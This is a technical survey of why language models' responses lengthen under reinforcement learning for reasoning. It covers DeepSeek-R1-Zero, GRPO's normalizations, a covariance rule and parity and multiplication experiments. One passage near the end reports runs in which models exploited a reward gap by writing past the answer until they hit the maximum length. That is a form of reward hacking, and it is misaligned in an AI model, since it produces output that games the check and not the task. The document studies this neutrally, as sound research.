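# Why responses grow longer when language models are trained by reinforcement learning to reason

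## The observed lengthening and the training method behind it

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train these models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Accuracy usually rises, and response length, which counts all tokens in the output including the reasoning, often rises with it, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Each extra token takes computing time, so it matters whether the added text helps solve problems or is only a side effect of the training. Researchers disagree about this, and several different mechanisms could produce the same increase in length.

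The best-known curve comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The revised preprint and the *Nature* article give the same figures.

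### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It was a base model, which means it had been trained only to predict the next token, not to answer questions or follow instructions. The usual next step is to fine-tune a base model on worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped that step, on the hypothesis that human solutions would limit what the model could discover, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It used a short template to ask the model for its reasoning between one pair of tags, then its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags, and neither part depended on length.

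Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 problems. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Over the same steps, the average response length, measured on the training problems rather than on AIME, climbed steadily into the thousands of tokens.

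Guo and colleagues interpret the length as "thinking time". They argue that the model learned, without being told to, to spend more tokens exploring alternatives and checking its work, and that this improved its results. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the growth "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". As evidence, the team counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the figure is a plain count, text that had grown fivefold with no change of style would show much the same increase. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also found some of the same language in DeepSeek-V3-Base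 before any reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports a change to the training setup. Until step 8,200, responses were cut off at 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek then doubled the limit to 65,536, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that step. DeepSeek attributes the jumps to the new limit, which was also introduced close to the spikes in "wait". At least one stretch of the curve therefore has a known cause other than the model gradually adapting.

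Responses have also grown longer in work outside DeepSeek. *Recent reasoning research*, a survey of later work in the newsletter Interconnects, describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trained a base model with a different algorithm and rewarded only correctness, not format. The model's responses still grew substantially, so a format reward is not necessary for the effect. Determining whether the training algorithm contributes is harder and requires some explanation of how the algorithms work.

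### From a mark to an update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or runs tests on code. In the simplest case, the reward $R(q,o)$ for response $o$ to problem $q$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues used this rule, while Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, set the reward for code to the fraction of tests it passed and deducted 0.25 when the response lacked a properly marked code block. They also point out that a program that compares strings may wrongly reject a correct answer, such as $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ when the reference answer is the equal expression $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$.

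The model is treated as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, which is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives response $o$ to problem $q$. The system samples a response one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities and appending it to the text. The response ends when the system draws a special end token, or when the text reaches the maximum length and the system cuts it off, which is called truncation. A truncated response usually has no final answer, so it usually receives no reward.

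The goal of training is to raise the average reward. The reward is a verdict on finished text, and nobody can differentiate a verdict with respect to the network's parameters. Policy-gradient methods get round this by differentiating the probability of the text instead:

$$
\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(q,o)-B(q)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]
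$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $o_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{<t}$ is everything before that token. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over problems and sampled responses. Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely at that position. The factor in front determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

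That factor is the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than the baseline $B(q)$, the expected score. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the gradient unchanged on average and makes it less noisy, but it changes the effect of individual samples. A wrong answer with reward 0 contributes nothing without a baseline, but with one its advantage is negative, and the update makes every token in it less likely.

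A correct final answer raises the probability of every token that came before it, whether the token belonged to a decisive step or a detour. A wrong answer lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the sound steps and the end token. The formula does not include length as a goal. Length changes because the model becomes more or less likely to emit the end token at a given point, or to write the kind of text that postpones it.

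### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a limit on each update and a value model to this basic scheme. The limit is needed because generating responses takes a lot of compute, so a system often takes several update steps on one batch, and after the first step the batch no longer comes from the current policy. PPO compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and its objective gives no further gain once the ratio has moved too far. The value model is another network of about the policy's size. It predicts the final reward from the response so far, which provides a separate baseline at each token.

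*DeepSeek-R1* argues that long reasoning makes that prediction hard because a response may later revise or contradict its beginning. PPO was also sensitive to λ, a setting that controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the value model. In DeepSeek's test on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than the company's own method with λ at the common default of 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1.0.

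DeepSeek's own method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops the value model. The system samples a group of responses to the same problem and scores each one against the group's average. In the form that Liu and colleagues restate, with the penalty term that DeepSeek kept and they left out, the objective to maximize is

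$$
J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\right)\right]
$$

with

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad
\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma} .
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

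- $q$ is the problem, $G$ the number of responses in the group (16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and $o_i$ the $i$-th response, with $|o_i|$ tokens and reward $R_i$.
- $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of that response and $o_{i,<t}$ the text before it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the copy of it that produced the responses, so $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since then.
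- $\epsilon$ sets the limit on the update. For a response with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once a token is $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before; for a negative advantage, it stops once the token has fallen to $1-\epsilon$ times its old probability.
- $\hat A_i$ is the advantage, the same for every token of the response, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
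- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Two divisions in this objective have nothing to do with correctness. The first divides $R_i-\mu$ by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of 16 is correct, it gets about +3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26. In general, when a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct responses and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the raw differences when half the responses are correct and multiplies them by about four when one in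 sixteen is, so problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails get extra weight. When all responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

The other division is by response length, $1/|o_i|$, and is known as length normalization. Each token carries the weight $\hat A_i/|o_i|$, so a token in a 5,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 500-token response with the same advantage. Researchers have long disputed whether this makes wrong answers grow longer during training. Liu and colleagues write the PPO objective as a sum over tokens without this division, but they found that the common open-source implementations of PPO divide by length anyway.

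It is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training divided by response length. Both versions of DeepSeek's paper print the objective with one probability ratio for the whole response and no factor $1/|o_i|$. At the first update step, the gradient of that ratio is a plain sum over the response's tokens, so the printed formula, taken literally, has no length normalization. *DeepSeekMath* includes the factor. A printed formula is weak evidence either way of what the code computed, so explaining this particular curve by length normalization requires an assumption about DeepSeek's code.

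Interconnects stresses that GRPO is closely related to PPO and simpler policy-gradient methods, and that batching and infrastructure often matter more than small algorithmic differences. But one such difference is relevant to response length. PPO implementations commonly subtract the drift penalty from the reward at each token, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the accumulated penalty may keep responses short. GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the loss.

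### What a rising average can contain

Published length curves usually plot the mean response length of a batch at each training step. This mean can rise for reasons largely unrelated to the model writing longer solutions to the same problems.

Average response length may rise because the mix of problems in the batch changes. Length depends heavily on the type of problem. In the data that DeepSeek later assembled for fine-tuning, responses to programming problems averaged 7,436 tokens and responses to logic problems 2,739. A batch split evenly between the two would average about 5,090 tokens, and one with three quarters programming about 6,260, a rise of 23% even if the responses to each type stayed the same length. Harder problems also get longer responses. DeepSeek-R1, the successor that DeepSeek built with additional training stages, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simpler problems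 in a set of recent mathematics contests and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Some training systems deliberately change the difficulty of the batch. Interconnects describes how the developers of Kimi k1.5 started with easier tasks and later returned more often to those the model did badly on, and how DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, discards problems on which all sampled responses earn the same reward. As a model improves, it starts to solve the easy problems every time, and DAPO then drops them from the batch. Measuring length on a fixed set of problems removes this effect.

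Correct and incorrect responses can also move apart. If a share $p$ of responses is correct, with average length $L_c$, and the rest are wrong, with average length $L_w$, then the overall mean is

$$
\bar L = p\,L_c + (1-p)\,L_w .
$$

A model that answers correctly 40% of the time, with correct responses averaging 600 tokens and wrong ones 900, has a mean response length of 780 tokens. If training raises accuracy to 60% and doubles the wrong responses to 1,800 tokens while the correct ones stay at 600, the mean rises to 1,080. The accuracy and length curves would look the same if the model were doing better by reasoning longer, even though its correct responses have not grown. The mean can also fall when neither kind of response gets shorter. If accuracy rises to 60% and both lengths stay the same, it drops to 720. Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect responses separately takes little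 extra work and shows whether either has changed.

Truncation lowers the measured mean length, because a response that would have run to 50,000 tokens is counted as 32,768 if that is the limit. If a tenth of responses are like this, raising the limit to 65,536 adds about 1,700 tokens to the mean before the policy has learned anything. Accuracy also rises, because some of those responses now reach a correct answer. This effect would produce a joint jump in length and accuracy like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's at step 8,200. Further learning under the higher limit could add to the jump, and a single averaged curve cannot separate the two effects.

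Finally, the added tokens may be filler. DeepSeek's early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced longer responses that tended to be repetitive and brought no meaningful gain on AIME. Interconnects reports that DAPO's developers saw gibberish and repeated words in very long samples. Other filler looks like useful work. For example, a mathematics answer may include code that is never run, or check a correct sum twice. DeepSeek acknowledges that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasons more than it needs to on simple questions. Because the update credits every token of a correct response equally, filler in correct responses becomes more probable along with the useful steps.

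### The rival accounts and how to test them

Five explanations of the growth are in play.

- Longer work solves more problems, so that correct responses are on average longer than incorrect ones to the same problem, and rewarding correctness also rewards length.
- On hard problems a first attempt usually fails, and training multiplies the checking and retrying that base models already do occasionally.
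- Dividing each response's loss by its length weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers, and wrong answers grow.
- Where most attempts fail, penalties for wrong answers fall on the act of stopping as well, and the model becomes less likely to end its response.
- Terms added to the reward, together with limits on length, push length up or down directly.

Several of these explanations may apply to the same training run. All five are compatible with accuracy and length rising together, so the DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve is not evidence for one over another. To show that a factor causes growth, an experimenter has to change only that factor, while keeping the base model, the problems, the rest of the reward and the number of training steps fixed, and measure both length and accuracy. If removing the factor shortens responses without lowering accuracy, the lost tokens contributed little to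 accuracy. If accuracy also falls, the first two explanations become more likely, though a length limit that cuts off unfinished answers would produce the same result.

Few comparisons isolate a single change to the training method. Liu and colleagues came close by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same MATH problems with and without GRPO's divisions. But their variant removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison alone does not show how much each contributed to the difference. DAPO changes the clipping, the choice of problems, the averaging of the loss and the treatment of overlong responses. DeepSeek changed the length limit at step 8,200, but measuring the effect would require a second run that continued under the old limit.

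Another difficulty is that two runs differing only in their random seed produce different curves, and the effect of the factor under test has to exceed that variation. Plesner and colleagues ran their main configurations with three to six seeds and most others with one, because each run took about 64 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek estimates at $202,000 in rented hardware. Few groups can afford to repeat a run of that size with one setting changed, so much of the controlled evidence comes from models hundreds of times smaller. DeepSeek's own failures with its 7- and 16-billion-parameter models are a reason for caution in applying this evidence to large models, which may have benefited from longer responses even if small ones did not.

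## How one training update changes the average response length

For a single problem, a short formula gives the direction and approximate size of the change in average response length after one training step, but it relies on some strong simplifications.

### The covariance rule

For one problem, we can treat each complete response $y$ as a single option with probability $\pi(y)$, length $L(y)$ and advantage $A(y)$. Let $w(y)$ be the weight that the loss gives to each token of that response. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two usual choices of $w$. Token-level averaging, which DAPO uses, counts every token in the group equally, so $w$ is the same for all responses and can be set to 1. Length normalization, which the original GRPO uses, sets $w(y)=1/L(y)$.

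Now assume that the update multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$
\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta\,w(y)A(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,e^{\eta\,w(y')A(y')} .
$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that this form, with $w=1$, is exact for a softmax policy under the natural policy gradient. A softmax policy has one adjustable number, or logit, per option, and the natural policy gradient measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities rather than the parameters. *No Free Lunch* (2025) repeats the derivation for language-model reasoning. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) adds the weight $1/L$ and derives the matching rule for very small steps.

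For small $\eta$ the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the new probability is approximately

$$
\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\approx\pi(y)\big[1+\eta\big(w(y)A(y)-\mathbb{E}[wA]\big)\big].
$$

Multiplying by $L(y)$ and summing over all responses gives the change in expected length:

$$
\Delta\mathbb{E}[L]\approx\eta\big(\mathbb{E}[L\,wA]-\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[wA]\big)=\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(L,wA).
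$$

The covariance is positive when longer responses tend to have higher weighted advantages. *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. For two policies a small step apart, the difference in expected length is $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(L,S)$, where $S(y)$ is the sum, over the tokens in the response, of how strongly the step pushes each token's log-probability. The simple rule is the special case in which $S$ equals $wA$, apart from a constant.

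### Equal weight for every token

With $w=1$ the expected advantage is zero, so only $\mathbb{E}[LA]$ remains. If the reward is 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of responses is correct, with $L_c$ and $L_w$ the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, then

$$
\Delta\mathbb{E}[L]\approx\eta\,p(1-p)\,(L_c-L_w).
$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which replaces $p(1-p)$ with its square root but doesn't change the sign. Length therefore rises exactly when correct responses to the problem are longer on average than incorrect ones. *Cliff* (2026) derives the same condition by summing advantage times length over a group, and calls GRPO a "faithful amplifier" of whatever link between length and correctness exists in the model's own samples.

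The update also limits how much the average length can grow. All correct responses have the same advantage, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the mix of lengths among them unchanged. The same is true of wrong responses. $L_c$ and $L_w$ therefore stay fixed, and the overall average can only move between them as accuracy changes. If a base model's correct responses to a problem average 600 tokens, no number of these updates will bring the average to 6,000. Growth on that scale requires unequal weights or something the rule leaves out.

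### Dividing by length

With $w=1/L$ the length cancels in the first term, which becomes $\mathbb{E}[A]=0$, and

$$
\Delta\mathbb{E}[L]\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[A/L]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[L]\,p(1-p)\,(h_w-h_c),
$$

where $h_c$ and $h_w$ are the averages of $1/L$ among correct and wrong responses. Short responses dominate these averages, and the result can contradict the ordinary means. Suppose that half the responses are correct and all of those have 200 tokens, while the wrong ones have 100 or 500 tokens equally often. Wrong responses are longer on average, 300 tokens against 200, so equal weights would shorten the output. But the average of $1/L$ is 0.006 for wrong responses and 0.005 for correct ones, so length normalization makes the output longer. The penalty per token is five times as heavy on the 100-token failures as on the 500-token ones, and probability drains from the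 short failures faster. The condition in *Cliff*, that lengthening occurs "when and only when" correct responses are longer, thus holds for equal weights but not for the original GRPO loss.

### An example with 100 and 300 tokens

The following numbers are an original calculation, not a published result. A model answers a problem with 100 or 300 tokens, and each length is right half the time, so the four outcomes have probability 25% each. The advantages after GRPO's normalization are +1 and −1. With $w=1/L$ and a deliberately large step, $\eta=30$, the exponential update gives:

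| Response | $wA$ | Factor before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, correct | +1/100 | 1.350 | 32.9% |
| 300 tokens, correct | +1/300 | 1.105 | 27.0% |
| 100 tokens, wrong | −1/100 | 0.741 | 18.1% |
| 300 tokens, wrong | −1/300 | 0.905 | 22.1% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to about 60%. The average correct response shrinks from 200 tokens to 190, and the average wrong response grows from 200 to 210. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this pattern under length normalization, where training only on correct samples favours shorter responses and training only on wrong samples favours longer ones.

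The overall average barely changes. To first order the change is exactly zero, because $1/L$ has the same average in both groups. The exact update gives 198.0 tokens, a drop of two tokens caused by the large step. With a step a tenth as large ($\eta=3$), the correct and wrong averages each move by one token, and the overall average falls by only 0.02, a hundredth of the earlier drop, as expected for a second-order error.

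The balance does not depend on half the answers being right. If only one response in sixteen is correct, with the same mix of lengths, the advantages are +3.87 for correct responses and −0.26 for wrong ones. Correct responses then shorten fifteen times as fast as wrong ones lengthen, but there are fifteen times as many wrong ones, so the two contributions still cancel. After the first step, correct responses include more short ones, so $h_c$ exceeds $h_w$, the contributions no longer cancel, and the overall average starts to fall. Length normalization can therefore make wrong answers longer without making the average response longer. Within this model, it raises the average only on problems where short responses are wrong more often than long ones.

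### Gaps within a problem and gaps in a batch

The rule compares responses to the same problem, but published comparisons often pool many problems, which can reverse the sign of the length difference between correct and wrong responses. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, with correct responses of 220 tokens and wrong ones of 200, and a hard problem 10% of the time, with correct responses of 820 tokens and wrong ones of 800. Correct responses are 20 tokens longer on each problem, so equal weights lengthen responses to both problems. If we pool equal numbers of responses from each problem, however, correct responses average 280 tokens and wrong ones 740.

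On 100 grade-school problems from the GSM8K test set, *R²PO* (2026) reports that a base model's correct answers averaged 212 tokens and its wrong ones 281. After 100 steps of GRPO, the averages were 212 and 295. Wrong answers grew slightly, but correct answers did not get shorter, unlike in the worked example. The base model's gap of about 70 tokens is pooled across problems, so it may mostly reflect harder problems. Huang and colleagues also found that wrong responses were systematically longer than correct ones during training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. If the gap also holds within individual problems, token-level averaging should shorten responses. If it comes from differences in difficulty, it can't be used to predict whether responses will grow or shrink.

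Pooled averages also shift when a model improves. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that as the model learns to solve hard problems, its long responses to them move from the incorrect pool to the correct one. That raises the average length of correct responses even if the responses to each problem stay the same length.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores clipping and the penalty for drifting from a reference policy. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, because the new and old probabilities are still equal, but it can change later updates from the same batch. Sampling has less effect on the update's direction. Schwab shows that when a batch average includes each response's own reward, the expected update is multiplied by $1-1/B$ for $B$ independent samples and keeps its direction, as long as there is no later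 division by the standard deviation.

The exponential form is a larger assumption. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a softmax model of whole responses, an ordinary GRPO step changes a response's logit in proportion to the sum of the advantages of its samples. A response that the model rarely samples therefore gets little reinforcement, however good it is. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that, as a result, the more common of two equally correct kinds of solution becomes even more common relative to the other. If a model produces a correct 100-token solution 40% of the time and a correct 300-token solution 10% of the time, its correct responses get shorter on average, even with equal weights. The ceiling at $L_c$ is then no longer exact, although these updates still only redistribute probability among responses that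 the model already samples.

A language model uses the same parameters for every response to every problem, rather than a separate logit for each response, so reinforcing one response also changes the probability of others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a similar first-order argument for the spread of a model's choices, warns that transformers involve "a much more complex gradient term" than simple softmax policies. In He and colleagues' general formula, $S$ includes these shared-parameter effects, so rewards and lengths alone are not enough to calculate it.

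In an example from Schwab, accuracy rises or falls depending on whether the policy is trained with the exponential update or the ordinary gradient. The policy fails in 100 steps with probability 10%, succeeds in one step with probability 10%, and succeeds in 100 steps with probability 80%. Under length normalization, the exponential update raises accuracy. The ordinary gradient on the same three logits lowers accuracy because it reduces the logit of the common long success the most, and some of that outcome's lost probability goes to failure. Both updates reduce average length. The first step doesn't determine the outcome of a run, however. In Schwab's simulation of a small branching task, length normalization reduced the average reward from 0.855 to 0.851 over the first 512 samples, but after 8,192 samples the average reward was 0.971 with normalization and 0.955 without it.

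It is uncertain how well such rules describe real training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested an analogous covariance formula for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and found that predicted and measured changes from step to step were generally only weakly correlated. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence about the direction of change over a longer stretch of training. It used the scores of a frozen value model as the reward, and those scores fell with length even among correct responses, from 0.92 to 0.61. It tested four degrees of correction for this length dependence, from none to full, and response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, respectively. The covariance rule is probably more reliable for predicting whether a reward pushes length up or down than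 for predicting the change at the next step.

### Where the rival explanations enter

If longer responses solve more problems, this affects the average length through the covariance, which makes $L_c-L_w$ on individual problems the quantity to measure. The choice of problems can change the sign of this difference. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, with the same vision-language model and algorithm, responses grew longer when the training data combined a visual reasoning set with a mathematics set, but collapsed in length when the data contained only the visual set. The paper suggests the choice of data as a possible reason.

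Reward terms and truncation affect the change in average length through the advantage, and length normalization affects it through $w$. With equal weights and no division by the standard deviation, a penalty of $\lambda$ per token adds $-\eta\lambda\operatorname{Var}(L)$ to the change. If half the responses to a problem have 100 tokens and half have 300, the variance is 10,000. At 50% accuracy, a penalty of 0.001 per token then cancels the increase that would result from correct responses being 40 tokens longer on average than incorrect ones.

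The other two explanations depend largely on what the rule omits. When checking and retrying succeed on a hard problem, they can make long responses to that problem more likely, which the covariance captures, but the habit spreads to other problems only through shared parameters. The explanation based on penalties for stopping requires assigning credit to individual tokens. The rule moves probability from a wrong 100-token response to all other responses in proportion to their current probabilities. If a language model instead lowers the probability of the end token after those 100 tokens, the probability moves specifically to longer responses that begin with the same 100 tokens.

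## Long answers reinforced because they are more often correct

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a small setting where longer attempts succeed more often than shorter ones and each step of the resulting growth in length is simple enough to calculate. They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly which long and short solutions each model had seen before reinforcement learning began.

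### Parity with and without working

The task is to find the parity of $d$ bits, which is their product when each bit is written as +1 or −1. The training data contain two kinds of solution. A short solution gives only the product. A long solution writes out the running product, one bit at a time, and ends with the same answer after $d$ tokens. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the short solution is −1 and the long one is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1. A fraction $p$ of the examples have long solutions.

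The long and short solutions in the data are always correct, but the long ones are much easier to learn. Each token of a long solution is the previous token multiplied by the next bit. A short solution requires the model to use all the bits in one step, and researchers believe that neural networks need a number of examples exponential in $d$ to learn this. Even a shallow transformer is large enough to represent the function, so the model is limited by the amount of data rather than by its size.

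Tsilivis and colleagues first trained transformers to predict the next token on 50-bit problems, with 256 new examples at each of 50,000 steps. The models learned the long solutions, but with short ones they were right only half the time. They also wrote long solutions with probability $p$, the fraction of training examples that were long. Their accuracy when sampling was therefore $p+(1-p)/2=(1+p)/2$, or 62.5% when a quarter of the examples were long.

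### How the long share grows

The effect of rewarding correct answers is easiest to calculate for STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round the model generates responses, the system discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. All the long responses survive, but only half of the short ones do. If the model again reproduces the proportions it was trained on, the long share after one round is

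$$
p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=2\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.
$$

The odds of a long response double each round. Starting from $p=0.05$ with 50 bits, and leaving out the end token, the formula gives:

| Round | Long share | Accuracy when sampling | Average length when sampling | Length under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
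| 0 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 54.8% | 5.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 58.7% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 64.8% | 15.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 72.9% | 23.4 | 50 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Its output changes abruptly, although the share of long responses, $p$, rises smoothly. A long solution always begins with the first bit, $x_1$, and half of the short guesses do so by chance, so $x_1$ is the more likely first token whenever $p$ is above zero. Of the responses that begin with $x_1$, a share $2p/(1+p)$ are long and continue, and the rest end there. Greedy decoding therefore stops after one token when $2p/(1+p)$ is below one half, which means $p<1/3$, and its answer is then right only half the time. Once $p$ passes 1/3, which happens in the fourth round of this example, it writes out the whole solution and is always right.

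The average length also grows past the covariance rule's limit for a single problem, which is 5.7 tokens at $p=0.05$. The parity models' average keeps rising towards 50 tokens because each round uses new strings of bits. Training on a lucky short guess doesn't help the model guess the next string, so half of its short answers are still wrong in the next round.

The same calculation works for other success rates. If long responses succeed with probability $a$ and short ones with probability $b$, and training changes neither, each round multiplies the odds of a long response by $a/b$. For parity, $a/b$ is 2. If long responses succeed 45% of the time and short ones 30%, the odds grow by half each round. The odds shrink if short responses succeed more often.

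### Training runs on parity

At $p=0.25$ the formula gives a long share of 0.4 after one round, already past the threshold. In the 50-bit runs at this value, Tsilivis and colleagues tried STaR, GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. With few exceptions, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a small number of samples, and responses grew from 1 token to 50. Length grew even though GRPO divided the loss by response length in these runs, as the covariance rule predicts when nearly all the wrong answers are one token long.

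Some runs failed. STaR became unstable when it sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and was rewarded only for the final answer. When reinforcement learning began too early in pre-training, responses could grow longer without the model learning the task. At $p=0.05$, the value in the table, none of the three algorithms worked reliably when started after 20,000 steps of pre-training, and they succeeded more often after 50,000. The formula assumes that the model has already learned the long solutions, and rare solutions take longer to learn.

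Responses also stayed short in some runs where the model could learn the short solution. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training alone sometimes eventually solved the task with one-token answers. In another variant, the data included medium-length solutions that skipped every second step. A model that switched to reinforcement learning after 5,000 training steps ended up writing almost only long solutions, while one that switched after 50,000 used both long and medium ones and was also fully accurate. A length penalty shortened the second model's responses without reducing accuracy, but the same penalty made training fail for the first model because it had not yet learned the medium solutions. Response length therefore depends on which solutions the model can already carry out when reinforcement learning starts, even if the task and the reward for correctness stay the same.

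Tsilivis and colleagues also added errors to the intermediate steps, so that long solutions accumulated mistakes. With a 10% error rate at each step, the pre-trained model's answers showed no apparent relation to the correct ones, but some combinations of algorithm and temperature still produced a model that solved the task. This result is harder to explain, because the formula predicts no growth if long responses are no more accurate than guesses. Tsilivis and colleagues leave this case to future work.

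### Multiplication and school mathematics

The second task was multiplying two numbers of four, five or seven digits. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was trained from scratch on 808,000 examples, some with the steps of long multiplication and some with only the answer. The gap in success rates between long and short answers is far wider than for parity, since a random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in $10^{10}$ attempts. When few examples included the steps, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pre-training, while sampled accuracy in some runs jumped to roughly the share of examples with steps. GRPO then quickly raised accuracy and made responses longer, but only if the starting model already got some answers right.

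In the hardest version, seven digits with 10% long examples, none of the three runs learned the long method, even after as much as 38 hours on a GPU, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. In a few other runs, the model learned to multiply correctly but not to stop. The reward checked only the number after the answer marker and did not penalize text after it, so responses grew to the maximum length. The evaluation code counted these responses as wrong. Part of the growth in those runs therefore came from a gap in the reward, not from better working.

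The Llama experiments are closer to normal practice. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a base model from Meta, on half of the GSM8K training problems, keeping the worked solution in 5% of the examples and only the answer in the rest. They then ran GRPO on the other half, with 32 responses per problem. The model soon matched the accuracy of a version fine-tuned only on worked solutions, and its responses grew longer as its accuracy rose.

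A sample from the first GRPO step shows how noisy this process is on a single problem. The correct answer is a girl's age, 13. Most of the 32 responses contain no working, only filler such as a date or a phrase copied from the instructions. Only one is correct, and its "reasoning" is just a remark that it could not solve the problem. The one response with several steps of working gives 118. The update on this problem therefore reinforces a lucky short guess. Working through a problem is an advantage only on average, over many problems.

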